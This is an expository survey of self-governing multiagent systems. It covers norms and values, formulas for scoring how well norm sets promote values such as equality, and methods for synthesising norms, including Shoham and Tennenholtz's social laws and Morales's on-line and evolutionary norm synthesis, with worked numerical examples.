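# Multiagent systems that analyse and revise their own norms to promote values

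## Norms, values and what self-governance adds

A multiagent system consists of several autonomous decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment. The agents may be programs, robots or people, and each pursues its own goals. Examples include vehicles that exchange traffic data and households that both draw power from a local grid and feed power back into it. No agent controls the others, but each agent's actions affect what the others can achieve, so the system needs some way to keep agents from blocking or harming one another. Researchers often do this with norms, which are explicit rules that oblige, permit or forbid behaviour. Designers usually write the norms before the system starts running. In a self-governing system, the agents would take over part of that work by proposing norms, judging them by values such as safety or equality, and changing them once they no longer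 serve those values.

### Norms, conventions and constraints

Multiagent research typically uses "norm" to mean a prohibition, a permission, an obligation or a dispensation (a release from an obligation), according to *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022). This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, which includes laws, customs and what most people do. Many norms carry a sanction for agents that break them. All the norms in force make up the norm set, which many papers call a normative system.

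A convention, by contrast, is a shared pattern of behaviour that nobody wrote down. For example, robots in a corridor may all come to pass on the right because each has learned that this avoids collisions. Studies of how conventions spread need a threshold for when one counts as established. According to Kampik and colleagues, most of the literature sets it at 90% of the agents. Some studies use 100%, which is hard to reach, and others use a simple majority, at which the population may swing back and forth between patterns.

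How a rule can be revised depends on where it exists. A convention exists only in the agents' behaviour, so they have no text to examine or amend, and it changes only as individual agents change their habits. An explicit norm is written down outside the agents, so they can inspect it and argue about it, and an amendment applies to the whole population at once. *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) raises the possibility of encoding implicit behaviour as explicit norms, which would turn a successful habit into a rule that agents can debate.

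Writing a norm down does not ensure that agents follow it. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, treats compliance as a separate design problem. The system can regiment the norm, which means making the forbidden act impossible, or it can leave the act possible and detect and punish violations. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), illustrates the difference with a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account never goes into the red, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Regimentation therefore works only on actions that the system itself controls. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint nobody can violate seems closer to a law of physics than to a norm.

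Where regimentation is available, it needs no policing and produces no offenders, but Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on it in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. A taxi with a hard speed cap could not do this, and designers can write constraints that fit every situation only in small, controlled environments. If agents break a norm and can say why, their reasons may also point to a fault in the norm.

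Slavkovik and colleagues therefore want the system to sort intentional violations before responding to them. It would punish an agent that speeds merely to save time, but waive the penalty for the taxi with the sick passenger. It would also penalise an agent that breaks a norm openly to get it changed, but log the act as a signal for reform. Trolls, which break norms just to be seen breaking them, would be penalised too, and the system would ignore their violations when it considers reform. The design has not been implemented, even as a toy version, because Slavkovik and colleagues judged that building one would teach them no more than conceptual analysis could. The design also depends on agents supplying reasons for what they did, and agents have an obvious motive to give false ones, such as claiming to carry a sick passenger to avoid a speeding penalty.

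### Values

A speed limit usually exists to promote safety, which is a value. This research draws its account of values from social psychology, particularly Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share, two of which matter most here. Values transcend specific actions and situations, which in Schwartz's account is what separates them from norms. They also serve as standards by which people evaluate actions, policies, other people and events. "Robots must stay below one metre per second in this corridor" is a norm. Safety is more abstract. It applies equally to the corridor, the lift and the car park, and it is a standard for judging whether one metre per second was a good choice.

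Two further features of values make norms hard to choose. People rank their values by importance, and almost any action bears on more than one of them, so trade-offs between values guide behaviour. Schwartz observes that people are seldom aware of their values until a decision brings two of them into conflict. Similarly, a speed limit seems uncontroversial until it delays someone's delivery. Schwartz also describes values as beliefs inseparable from feeling, an aspect that has no counterpart in a software agent that judges outcomes by a formula.

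A value such as equality is too abstract to settle which norms to adopt until someone has decided how to measure it. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) criticises AI research for usually treating values as labels, such as "fairness", without formally defining them. Income inequality alone can be measured with many competing formulas, such as the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Most of the formal methods start by choosing one such formula as the value function, which scores how far a state of the system promotes the value.

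### Why let agents change the rules?

Norms fixed at design time may prove inadequate. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) argue in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* that in many cases designers cannot foresee every state that the software and its surroundings will reach, let alone write adequate norms for each. Even well-chosen norms can become outdated. Kampik and colleagues point out that the mix of agents in an open system changes over time, and so do the system's goals. Their running example is a vaccination programme whose eligibility rules may change whenever a new variant of the virus appears.

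Human designers can handle such changes by rewriting the norms and restarting the system, which may be good enough for a vaccination programme. But *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, addresses systems such as wireless networks and electricity grids, where decisions come too fast and too often for an operator to step in.

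The usual model for self-governing agents is the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that sustained shared resources under rules they made themselves, although game theory predicted that they would exhaust those resources. She drew eight principles from the lasting cases, one of which is that the people affected by the rules take part in choosing and modifying them. Pitt and colleagues translated six of the eight into formal logic. They borrow her account because open agent systems face a similar problem, with scarce resources, no central controller, and members who break rules by accident and on purpose.

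### Agents that can take part

Few agents are equipped for this. Kampik and colleagues distinguish three grades of agent by what they can do with a norm. A norm-unaware agent does not understand norms, so something external must make it comply, as a speed governor does with a motor. A norm-aware agent can recognise a norm and decide whether to follow it, weighing its goals against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. A value-aware agent can also help to create and revise norms, because it can reason about which values a norm supports. Faced with the corridor's speed limit, a norm-aware robot works out whether speeding is worth the fine. A value-aware robot can point out that the limit doesn't improve safety at three in the morning, when the corridor is empty, and propose a limit for daytime only.

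Osman defines "value-aware" differently. Her value-aware AI system identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Kampik and colleagues leave open whose values the agent reasons about and do not require it to explain anything, but it must be able to take part in making norms. A system can therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. Osman's group is working with a hospital in Barcelona on software that would tell doctors how well a possible treatment fits four principles of medical ethics. Such a program could meet her definition without dealing with norms. An agent that votes on norms according to its owner's priorities, but does not explain its votes, would meet Kampik and colleagues' definition but not Osman's.

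Self-governance requires the ability that Kampik and colleagues describe. Osman's requirement of an explanation matters because people would otherwise find it hard to check whether the agents had understood the values.

### The cycle of self-governance

A system that governed itself completely would have to notice a problem, propose norms that might solve it, estimate how each would affect the relevant values, analyse the proposed norms alongside those already in force, decide, enact the decision and monitor the result, which would reveal the next problem. Noriega and colleagues describe a shorter life cycle, in which an authority or the agents themselves issue a regulation, agents obey or disobey it, and someone enforces, updates and finally revokes it. That cycle starts with a norm that already exists, so it leaves out most of the reasoning about values, which happens earlier.

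Suppose delivery robots from several companies share a 400-metre hospital corridor with staff and visitors. One norm requires the robots to keep to the right, and another requires them to carry blood samples the length of the corridor to the laboratory within five minutes. Over several weeks, the corridor's sensors record more and more near-collisions with people. The system can detect this problem only because someone decided earlier that near-collisions count against safety.

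The robots then propose rules. One suggests a speed limit of one metre per second at all times, and another suggests the same limit during visiting hours only. Both robots need to be able to formulate a rule. Kampik and colleagues mention an easier option for less capable agents, which can ask the regulator for permission to do a particular thing in a particular situation and leave the wording to the regulator. For instance, a robot might ask to overtake on the left when nobody is around.

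The system estimates the effects of each proposal by simulating a typical day, counting near-collisions to measure safety and late deliveries to measure punctuality. The permanent limit might prevent the most near-collisions but cause the most late deliveries, while the visiting-hours limit might do somewhat worse on safety and much better on punctuality. The simulation cannot determine how many late deliveries one avoided collision is worth.

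Analysis then shows that the new speed limit conflicts with the five-minute rule, a problem that neither score reflects. At one metre per second, a robot carrying a blood sample would take six minutes and forty seconds to cover the corridor, so the proposal needs an exemption. Analysis might also show that keeping to the right adds almost nothing to safety once the robots move slowly.

The robots now have to decide, and their owners rank the two values differently. The pharmacy cares most about punctuality, and the company whose robots guide visitors cares most about safety. If the robots vote, each must be able to predict what the new norm would do and needs a policy on whether to vote for its own benefit or for everyone's. Kampik and colleagues leave the choice of policy open. Another question is who set the voting procedure. Ostrom's scheme, as Pitt and colleagues present it, has three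 levels: operational rules such as the speed limit, collective-choice rules for selecting those, and constitutional rules that determine who may shape the collective-choice rules and how. Agents deliberating at one level treat the level above as fixed, although another forum may be able to change it.

If they adopt the visiting-hours limit, with the exemption for blood samples, a robot halfway through a delivery that it planned at two metres per second must find a new plan, because the old one now breaks the limit. The hospital must also choose between regimentation and enforcement. To regiment the limit, it could cap the robots' motors, if the companies gave it that much control. To enforce the limit, it could measure speeds and bar offenders from the corridor for an hour.

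Monitoring shows whether the choice was right. If near-collisions fall, the norm is working. If robots keep speeding in the last half hour of visiting time and report that the corridor was empty, the norm's hours are probably wrong, and the cycle starts again. If the motors were capped instead, there would be no violations to learn from, and the mistake would show up only as late deliveries.

Most published systems automate one or two of these steps. Even a single research group tends to develop the pieces in separate projects. In Osman's survey of her group's work, one project synthesises norms for a simulated tax system and measures how much each norm contributes to a value. Another lets agents assess norms from the standpoint of other agents' values, which she expects could eventually help them negotiate over norms. A third adds fairness and equality to automated bargaining between individual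 agents but does not deal with norms.

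## Turning a value into a score for norms

To compare two speed limits for the hospital corridor, the robots had to simulate a day under each one and count near-collisions. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) generalises this comparison by scoring the situations that a norm leads to and using those scores to rate the norm. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses this approach as the basis of a method for designing norms.

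### States, paths and scores

Both papers describe the world as sets of states, actions and transitions. A state records everything relevant about the system at one moment, such as how much money each agent holds. A transition links a state to the one that follows when the agents act. A path is a chain of transitions, representing one possible history of the system.

Norms change which paths are possible. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a worker who receives a salary in a country without taxes becomes richer by the whole amount. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to a different state, in which the worker is richer by only 80% of the salary. Montes and Sierra describe a norm set N as restricting the transitions possible in an unregulated world to a subset, which also restricts the possible paths.

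A value enters the model as a value function, written f_v for a value v, which assigns every state a number from −1 to 1. A number near −1 means that the state strongly opposes the value, 0 means that it is neutral, and a number near 1 means that it strongly promotes the value. Montes and Sierra then define the alignment of a norm set with the value as

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

where E is the expected value over the paths that N allows. To compute it exactly, one would multiply the score of each path's last state by the probability of that path and add up the results. Most systems have far too many paths for this, so Montes and Sierra propose simulating a large random sample of paths, all of the same length, and averaging the scores of their last states. The relative alignment of two norm sets is the difference between their alignments:

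RAlgn(N1/N2, v) = Algn(N1, v) − Algn(N2, v)

A positive result means that N1 serves the value better than N2.

The probabilities depend on the agents as well as the norms, because agents choose among the actions still open to them and can break any norm that the system does not regiment. An alignment score therefore applies to a norm set together with a particular population, and may change when other agents join.

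### A worked example

Suppose four agents own 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, and the value is economic equality. Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent out of many owns everything. The index is the sum of the differences in wealth between all pairs of agents, counting each pair in both directions, divided by 2 × (number of agents)² × (average wealth). Here the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which adds up to 100, or 200 in both directions. The divisor is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so the Gini index is 0.25. The value function f = 1 − 2 × Gini converts the index to a scale from −1 to 1 and gives a score of 0.5.

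If a new norm takes 20% of each agent's wealth and shares the proceeds equally, the agents pay 2, 4, 6 and 8 coins, and each gets 5 back. They end up with 13, 21, 29 and 37 coins, so the Gini index falls to 0.20 and the score rises to 0.6. If their wealth would otherwise have stayed the same, the relative alignment of the tax compared with no tax is +0.1.

If the authority collects the tax only half the time, one path ends at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. The alignment is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the relative alignment drops to +0.05. Over two rounds there are four equally likely paths. On one, the authority collects twice, lowering the Gini index to 0.16 and raising the score to 0.68. On two it collects once (0.6), and on the last it never collects (0.5). The alignment is 0.595, compared with 0.68 under perfect collection, so weak enforcement removes nearly half of the improvement.

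Sierra and colleagues avoided estimating such probabilities by treating all transitions as equally likely, though they admitted that in reality they are not. In the one-round example, this assumption gives +0.05 whether the authority collects nine times in ten or once in ten, when the correct figures would be +0.09 and +0.01. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restated the model using Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions, and kept the assumption for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their version has not been validated empirically.

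### Choices hidden in the formula

The arithmetic is simple, but the designer must first make several decisions, any of which can reverse the ranking of two norms.

One option is to score only the final state, which ignores what the agents go through on the way. For example, two rounds of the 20% tax can be compared with a harsher two-round scheme. In the first round of that scheme, every agent pays a flat levy of 8 coins, which leaves them with 2, 12, 22 and 32. In the second, the authority splits the 32 coins collected between the two poorest agents, so the four end up with 18, 28, 22 and 32. The levy's final score is 0.76, higher than the tax's 0.68. But after the first round of the levy, the poorest agent had 2 coins left and the score was 0.26. The tax scores higher if the designer averages the scores after each round (0.64 to 0.51) or uses only the lowest one (0.60 to 0.26).

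Montes and Sierra use the final state, though they mention the average and the minimum as alternatives. Using the final state may be reasonable for the distribution of wealth, but it is hard to defend for safety, because a corridor can be calm at closing time even if there was a collision at noon.

In their original measure, Sierra and colleagues gave each agent a preference between any two states, again from −1 to 1. They defined alignment as the average preference for the next state over the current one, across all transitions on all paths. One of their formulas for equality defines this preference as the difference between the two states' scores, so the intermediate scores cancel out when the preferences along a path are added. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 followed by one from 0.6 to 0.68 gives a total of 0.18, as does any other route from 0.5 to 0.68. With this formula, for paths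 of equal length, the ranking again depends only on the final state.

A score that measures change also gives no credit for maintaining a good state. In Barez and Torr's driving example, always driving slowly keeps the car safe throughout and scores 0 for alignment with safety, while a norm of driving fast whenever the car is safe scores about −0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a car that had crashed and stayed crashed would also score 0.

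The choice of index matters too. Under a third norm for the four agents, the richest pays 8 coins to the second-poorest. The Gini index and the Theil index can both measure the resulting inequality, and a lower figure means less inequality on either index. The Theil index divides each agent's wealth by the average, multiplies that ratio by its natural logarithm, and averages the results.

| Norm | Wealth afterwards | Gini | Theil |
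|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| 20% tax, shared equally | 13, 21, 29, 37 | 0.20 | 0.066 |
| Richest pays 8 to second-poorest | 10, 28, 30, 32 | 0.17 | 0.074 |

The direct payment is the better norm for equality under the Gini index, but the tax is better under the Theil index, because that index gives more weight to the poorest agent, who gains nothing from the payment. Both indices are valid, so the designer has to choose between them by deciding whose poverty matters most.

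Sierra and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the choice of formula made an even larger difference. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma ten times. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other earns nothing. Sierra and colleagues compared no tax, an incremental tax (3 on a gain of 6, and 5 on a gain of 9) and a flat tax of one third. They scored these norms from one player's standpoint, using four formulas offered as different interpretations of equality.

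When that player always cooperated and the other chose at random, the incremental tax ranked first under the formula that compares the players' accumulated gains, and the other two norms tied. The tie makes sense, since taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between their gains unchanged. Under two formulas that mix equality with personal gain, all three norms tied. Under the fourth formula, which counts only personal gain, having no tax ranked first and the incremental tax last. It is odd to call that an interpretation of equality, but the model allows a designer to do so.

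Most norms also affect more than one value. In their tax model, Montes and Sierra pair equality with fairness, by which they mean that tax evaders should end up in the poorest fifth of the population. They multiply the two scores, which favours balanced scores. A norm set that scores 0.4 on both values gets 0.16, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09 despite its higher average.

Two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, so Montes and Sierra reverse the sign in that case. They make no correction when only one score is negative, so raising the positive score lowers the combined score. If fairness is −0.5, an equality score of 0.9 gives −0.45, while an equality score of 0.1 gives −0.05, and a program searching for the highest combined score would choose the less equal society.

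Averaging avoids this fault, but it lets a large gain on one value offset a loss on another. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) suggests thresholds instead. Each value has a satisfactory level, set higher for more important values, and the agent aims to reach that level rather than maximise any value. If the threshold for equality were 0.55, one round of the 20% tax would be enough, and the agent could turn to its other values. When agents score the same state differently, combining their scores is a further problem.

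### From abstract values to checkable properties

Economists have ready-made indexes for inequality, but most values have none. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes representing a value as a taxonomy, a graph with a broad concept such as fairness at the top and narrower concepts below it. The nodes at the bottom are properties that a program can test in any state of the system, and the alignment score depends on how far the system satisfies them. A narrower concept can sit under several broader ones, as equal treatment does under both equality and social justice. Each node can also have a number for its importance, which must match the average importance of the nodes directly below it.

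Osman and d'Inverno's running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks within their social network. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without ever offering it. One possible property compares how often a member has asked for help with how often others have chosen that member to help. Osman and d'Inverno note that some members might volunteer repeatedly without anyone choosing them, and the app would then stop them from asking for help. A revised property would count a member's offers to help instead.

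In another community, volunteers supported older people, who were meant to ask for help freely without giving anything back. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers, so the matching property measures how far the actual distribution of tasks departs from an even one. In Osman and d'Inverno's illustration, this community sets the importance of both give-and-take properties to 0 and that of the even workload to 0.9. A norm that blocks members who never volunteer could therefore score well on fairness in the single parents' community without improving fairness in this one.

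The taxonomy helps people locate a disagreement, because two communities can see that they share the concept of fairness and differ only on what falls under it. Osman and d'Inverno leave engineers to write the properties, and mistakes are easy to make at this step. Their own printed formula for balanced give and take requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, the reverse of what their text describes. A program that used this formula would count members as fair only if they asked for more help than they offered.

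The averaging rule can also have unwanted effects. If fairness has one concept below it with an importance of 0.9, and somebody adds another with an importance of 0.1, the importance of fairness falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though nobody cares less about it.

### Learning the formula from people

For its software at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, Osman's group is trying to derive value functions from the judgements of medical staff. The values are four ethical principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, reports that the group began by talking to three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024. The discussions produced equations only for beneficence and non-maleficence, and these reflected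 only the three doctors' views.

The group therefore designed a study on the assumption that doctors find it easier to judge a concrete case than to define harm. Five professionals review 75 real cases and mark those in which an action might promote one principle at the expense of another. The researchers then vary the marked cases to create about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses each take 15 of these and predict how the proposed action would change the patient's condition, which the researchers describe with criteria such as frailty, pain and the ability to live independently.

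In the next phase, each participant judges 45 different cases, seeing the predicted changes but not the diagnosis. For each principle, they say whether the action promoted it, demoted it or left it unaffected. Three people judge every case. An evolutionary algorithm then combines the criteria using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to search for short expressions that reproduce the answers.

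Fitting one formula to several people's answers can hide their disagreements. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest measuring the fit by the mean absolute error. If two doctors say that an action promoted beneficence (1) and a third says it demoted beneficence (−1), the error for that case is smallest when the formula gives 1, just as it would be if all three had agreed. The published design also lists the participant's own answer among the terms the algorithm may use in a formula. Unless the researchers remove it, the algorithm can get a perfect fit with a formula that repeats the answer. The group cannot yet fit a formula for justice, because judging justice requires comparing a patient's treatment with how the hospital treated similar patients, and the group has not identified suitable variables.

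Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write in their conclusion that they conducted the study, but they report neither the participants' answers nor a learned formula. In 2025, Osman still described the study as ongoing. So neither paper shows whether the answers are consistent enough for a short formula to fit them, or whether doctors would accept the formula as describing their own principles. Related work includes *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's aims from their behaviour.

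### Judging norms by their effects or their content

Alignment scores reflect what happens after a norm takes effect. Montes and Sierra call this a consequentialist view and contrast it with the deontological view that a norm supports a value because of what the norm requires. On the second view, a rule that doctors must tell patients the truth supports honesty by its content, so a designer can record this without running a simulation. Montes and Sierra see this view as implicit in the work of Serramià and colleagues, whose method starts from a list of the values each norm supports.

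Montes and colleagues reject the deontological view. They write that a norm "is not moral in itself" but only to the extent that its effects agree with the members' values. In the four-agent example, the 20% tax promotes equality if everyone pays it, but reduces equality if the two richer agents evade it and still collect their share of the proceeds. A designer who had labelled the tax as supporting equality would have no way to notice this. The two poorer agents pay 2 and 4 coins, everyone gets 1.5 back, and the four end up with 9.5, 17.5, 31.5 and 41.5. The Gini index rises to 0.275, the score falls to 0.45, and the relative alignment of the tax is −0.05.

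For some values, though, the outcome seems to be the wrong basis for judging a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, following the bioethicist Robert Veatch, treat beneficence and non-maleficence as matters of consequences, but autonomy and justice as matters of duty. A doctor who misinforms a patient violates autonomy even if the treatment succeeds. Their proposed formula for autonomy therefore checks three norms instead of the patient's health: the doctor must inform the patient, respect the patient's wishes and refrain from coercion. Montes, Osman and Sierra co-wrote this paper, so three leading advocates of judging norms by their effects have accepted judging them by content for two of these four principles. Judging by content also has the practical advantage of not depending on an accurate simulation.

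A consequentialist can reply that the state should record what people did as well as the results. Osman and d'Inverno allow this because their properties can apply to actions themselves, as in a rule that lying is never acceptable. A state in which a doctor has lied could then score −1 on honesty even if the patient recovers.

But because alignment is an average, it allows trade-offs. A norm set that leads to a lie on one path in a hundred and perfect honesty on the rest scores 0.98, and a small gain on another value could make up for the difference. Anyone who thinks that lying is never acceptable would object. Scoring a norm set by its worst path would come closer to a prohibition. The proposed formula for autonomy has a similar weakness, because it is a weighted sum of the three norms. With equal weights, a doctor who informs a patient and respects their wishes, but lets relatives pressure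 the patient into the decision, still gets two thirds of the full score.

The better approach probably depends on the value. Montes and Sierra complain that designers who judge norms by their content assign values to them "without further justification". This is a serious objection to labelling a tax as egalitarian, because a tax's effect on equality depends on who pays it. The objection is much weaker when a rule that forbids doctors to misinform patients is labelled as respecting autonomy, because not misinforming patients is part of respecting their autonomy.

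## Generating candidate norms from conflicts and competition

An alignment score can compare norms only after someone has proposed them. In the hospital example, the robots suggested a speed limit, but the example didn't show how a program could come up with one. Researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, mostly without considering values. They look for norms that stop agents from obstructing or colliding with one another. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) describes including moral values as a much more recent concern.

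### Social laws computed in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, start from a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a social law, a set of restrictions that the designer fixes off-line, before the robots start. Every programmer obeys the law and can assume that the others do too. For example, if all robots keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

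Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote several such laws by hand for robots on an n-by-n grid. The quality of a law depends on what the robots can perceive. If they cannot sense each other, they can all follow one snaking route through every cell without stopping. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel almost the whole grid, roughly n² steps, to reach a nearby cell.

If the robots can see the cells next to them, a better law is to divide the grid into blocks separated by one-way streets. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and robots follow a prescribed route inside each block. A trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps under this law, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long. Each side of a block has twice as many cells as there are robots, so the designer needs to know roughly how many robots there will be. If many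 more robots arrived, someone would have to redraw the streets.

The second half of the paper is about whether a program could find the law instead. The designer supplies the states an agent can be in, the available actions, and the effects of each action under each possible law. The designer also chooses focal states, which agents may need to start from or reach. A social law lists actions and the conditions under which it forbids them. It counts as useful if an agent in any focal state has a permitted plan that is certain to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do. A law with too few restrictions lets other agents ruin the plan, while one with too many forbids actions the agent needs.

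When several laws pass this test, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing the one that constrains agents least, so that they can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means a program can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. They also considered a slow computation tolerable because the designer needs to run it only once.

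Designing norms once is not enough in an open system, where agents come and go. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that the designer may not know the agents' makeup in advance, and that this makeup may change. They also assume that every agent obeys the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if different designers build the agents, some agents may consider it irrational to follow a law.

### From a collision to a norm

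On-line methods create norms while the system is running. One such method lets conventions emerge among the agents, but Morales (2015) objects in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built by outsiders may be unable or unwilling to take part. Agents in such studies also usually choose from options the researcher provides at the start, such as driving on the left or right, so the process selects norms rather than creating new ones.

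Morales has an outside program watch the agents, write norms and publish them. The agents only have to understand the norms and decide whether to obey. His main test case is a simulated junction of two roads, where cars move one cell per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Each car sees the cell directly ahead and the cells to the left and right of that one.

Suppose two cars drive into the same cell and collide. The observer detects a conflict because the designer has defined collisions as conflicts. It then examines the situation one tick earlier. Car A had a car on its right, car B had a car on its left, and both moved forward.

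The observer now has to decide whose action to forbid. The simplest of Morales's programs, called BASE, guesses which car was responsible by comparing the crash with similar past cases. If it selects car A, it creates a norm that forbids a car to go forward when there is another car on its right, which drivers know as "give way to the right". If it selects car B, it creates the opposite rule. Either rule would have prevented the crash, but the choice doesn't show which car was at fault, because both did the same thing.

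The norm is still a guess, so the observer tests it by watching what happens next. Because cars are free to disobey, the observer can learn from both obedience and violations. A norm is effective if cars that obey it avoid conflicts, and necessary if cars that break it get into them. If cars obey the new norm 50 times, with 2 collisions, and break it 20 times, with 15 collisions, the norm is both effective and necessary. If only one of the 20 violations had led to a collision, the norm would be just as effective but hardly necessary, since it would mostly make cars wait needlessly. The observer removes norms that perform badly on either measure.

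The test for necessity depends on disobedience. If every car obeyed, the observer could not tell a vital norm from a pointless one.

Creating one norm per situation soon leads to a long list, which takes agents time to process. Morales therefore developed programs that generalise norms. For example, a single norm for giving way to emergency vehicles can replace separate norms for police cars, ambulances and fire engines. IRON merges norms only when it has plenty of evidence, while SIMON needs much less and produces shorter lists. Merging early risks regulating situations that have never caused a conflict, so both programs can split a general norm again if part of it performs badly. Another program, LION, also drops norms that the rest of the set makes unnecessary, which leaves the agents more freedom.

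The same approach works on conflicts that are less obvious than a crash. In a simulated online community, users post content, some of it spam, pornography, violence or insults, and other users complain. The observer treats the complaints as conflicts and creates norms against the kinds of content that attract them. Morales argues that the observer should react quickly at a junction, where a delay could be fatal, but wait longer in the community, because a norm created after one complaint might reflect only one user's taste. Another program, DESMON, lets the designer set how much evidence a norm requires.

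BASE found norms that prevented collisions in the traffic simulations as long as the cars complied. Morales does not cover the agents' reasons for complying and includes no enforcement.

### Letting norms compete

A later method, presented in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017), takes compliance into account from the beginning. It applies evolutionary game theory to norms. In this theory, agents meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more than average spread because other agents copy them. More recent projects use evolutionary search on written constitutions for language-model agents.

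The process again starts with a collision and the situation one tick earlier. The program treats that situation as a game with two roles, the car on the left and the car on the right, so it does not have to guess who was responsible. It creates a norm for every way of forbidding "go", which gives four norms: never having to give way, giving way to a car on the right, giving way to a car on the left, and always giving way. The program assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars and scores each car 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely, and 1 if it gets through safely.

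The fitness of a norm is the average reward that cars earn with it, over both roles and all the norms that they may encounter in other cars. Recent rewards count for more than old ones. After each round, the program updates the share of cars that use the norm:

new share = old share + old share × (fitness of the norm − average fitness)

In an example from the paper, half the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. Cars that never give way always collide when they are on the left, so they score 0 there. On the right they score 1 if the other car yields, which happens half the time, so they average 0.5 there and their overall fitness is 0.25. Cars that give way to the right always score 0.7 on the left and also average 0.5 on the right, so their fitness is 0.6. The average fitness of all cars is 0.425, so the share that gives way rises from 50% to 58.75% in one round.

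A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents use it, no agent could do better by switching to another. If all cars give way to the right, and each is equally often on the left and on the right, each averages a payoff of 0.85. A car that switched to never giving way would crash whenever it was on the left and average 0.5. Always giving way would earn it 0.7, and giving way to the left only 0.35. Giving way to the right is therefore stable, and so, by symmetry, is giving way to the left. Always giving way is not stable, because a car that never gave way would get 1 every time while the others waited.

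### The traffic experiments

Morales and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid in which two roads cross. Cars start without norms, and each sees four cells. A round lasts 200 ticks, and a simulation ends when the share of every norm has stayed the same for 30 rounds. In 1,000 simulations with the rewards above, this took 54 rounds on average. The program identified 64 situations that each needed their own norm.

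In 12 of these situations, one of two cars has to stop. The cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%, as expected when two norms are equally good. In another 7, both cars have to stop, for example because a wreck blocks the road, and they always learned to do so. In the remaining 45, one car is following another. In 5 of these, the car is in a traffic jam, and the cars always learned to stop.

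The other 40 situations are less clear-cut, because the car in front may or may not stop. According to the paper's text, cars adopted a norm of stopping to keep a safe distance 90% of the time and a norm of driving on 10% of the time. A table in the paper reverses these figures, but the text fits the other results better. Setting the reward for stopping at 0.7 means that driving on earns more reward on average whenever the risk of a collision is below 30%, a threshold that few people who cared about safety would accept.

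Morales and colleagues then varied that reward from 0 to 1, with 1,000 simulations at each setting.

| Reward for stopping safely | Rounds until norms settled | Collisions avoided at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | None |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 281 to 189 | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 | 54 | Up to 93% |
| 1 | More than at 0.7 | All, because the cars no longer move |

At a reward of 0, cars gain nothing by stopping, so they adopt norms of never giving way. At a reward of 1, standing still is as good as driving, so all cars give way to each other and wait forever. Morales and colleagues conclude that cars that give enough weight to avoiding collisions converge in every simulation on norms that avoid them. This conclusion is too strong, because even the best settings that kept traffic moving left some collisions, as the 93% figure shows.

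In a separate test of stability, all cars started with a norm set from the first experiment, and the program added cars with random alternative norm sets in every round. Each simulation lasted 400 rounds, and one had produced 2,500 alternatives by round 200. Large groups of newcomers sometimes displaced the original set for a few rounds, but it prevailed in all 100 simulations.

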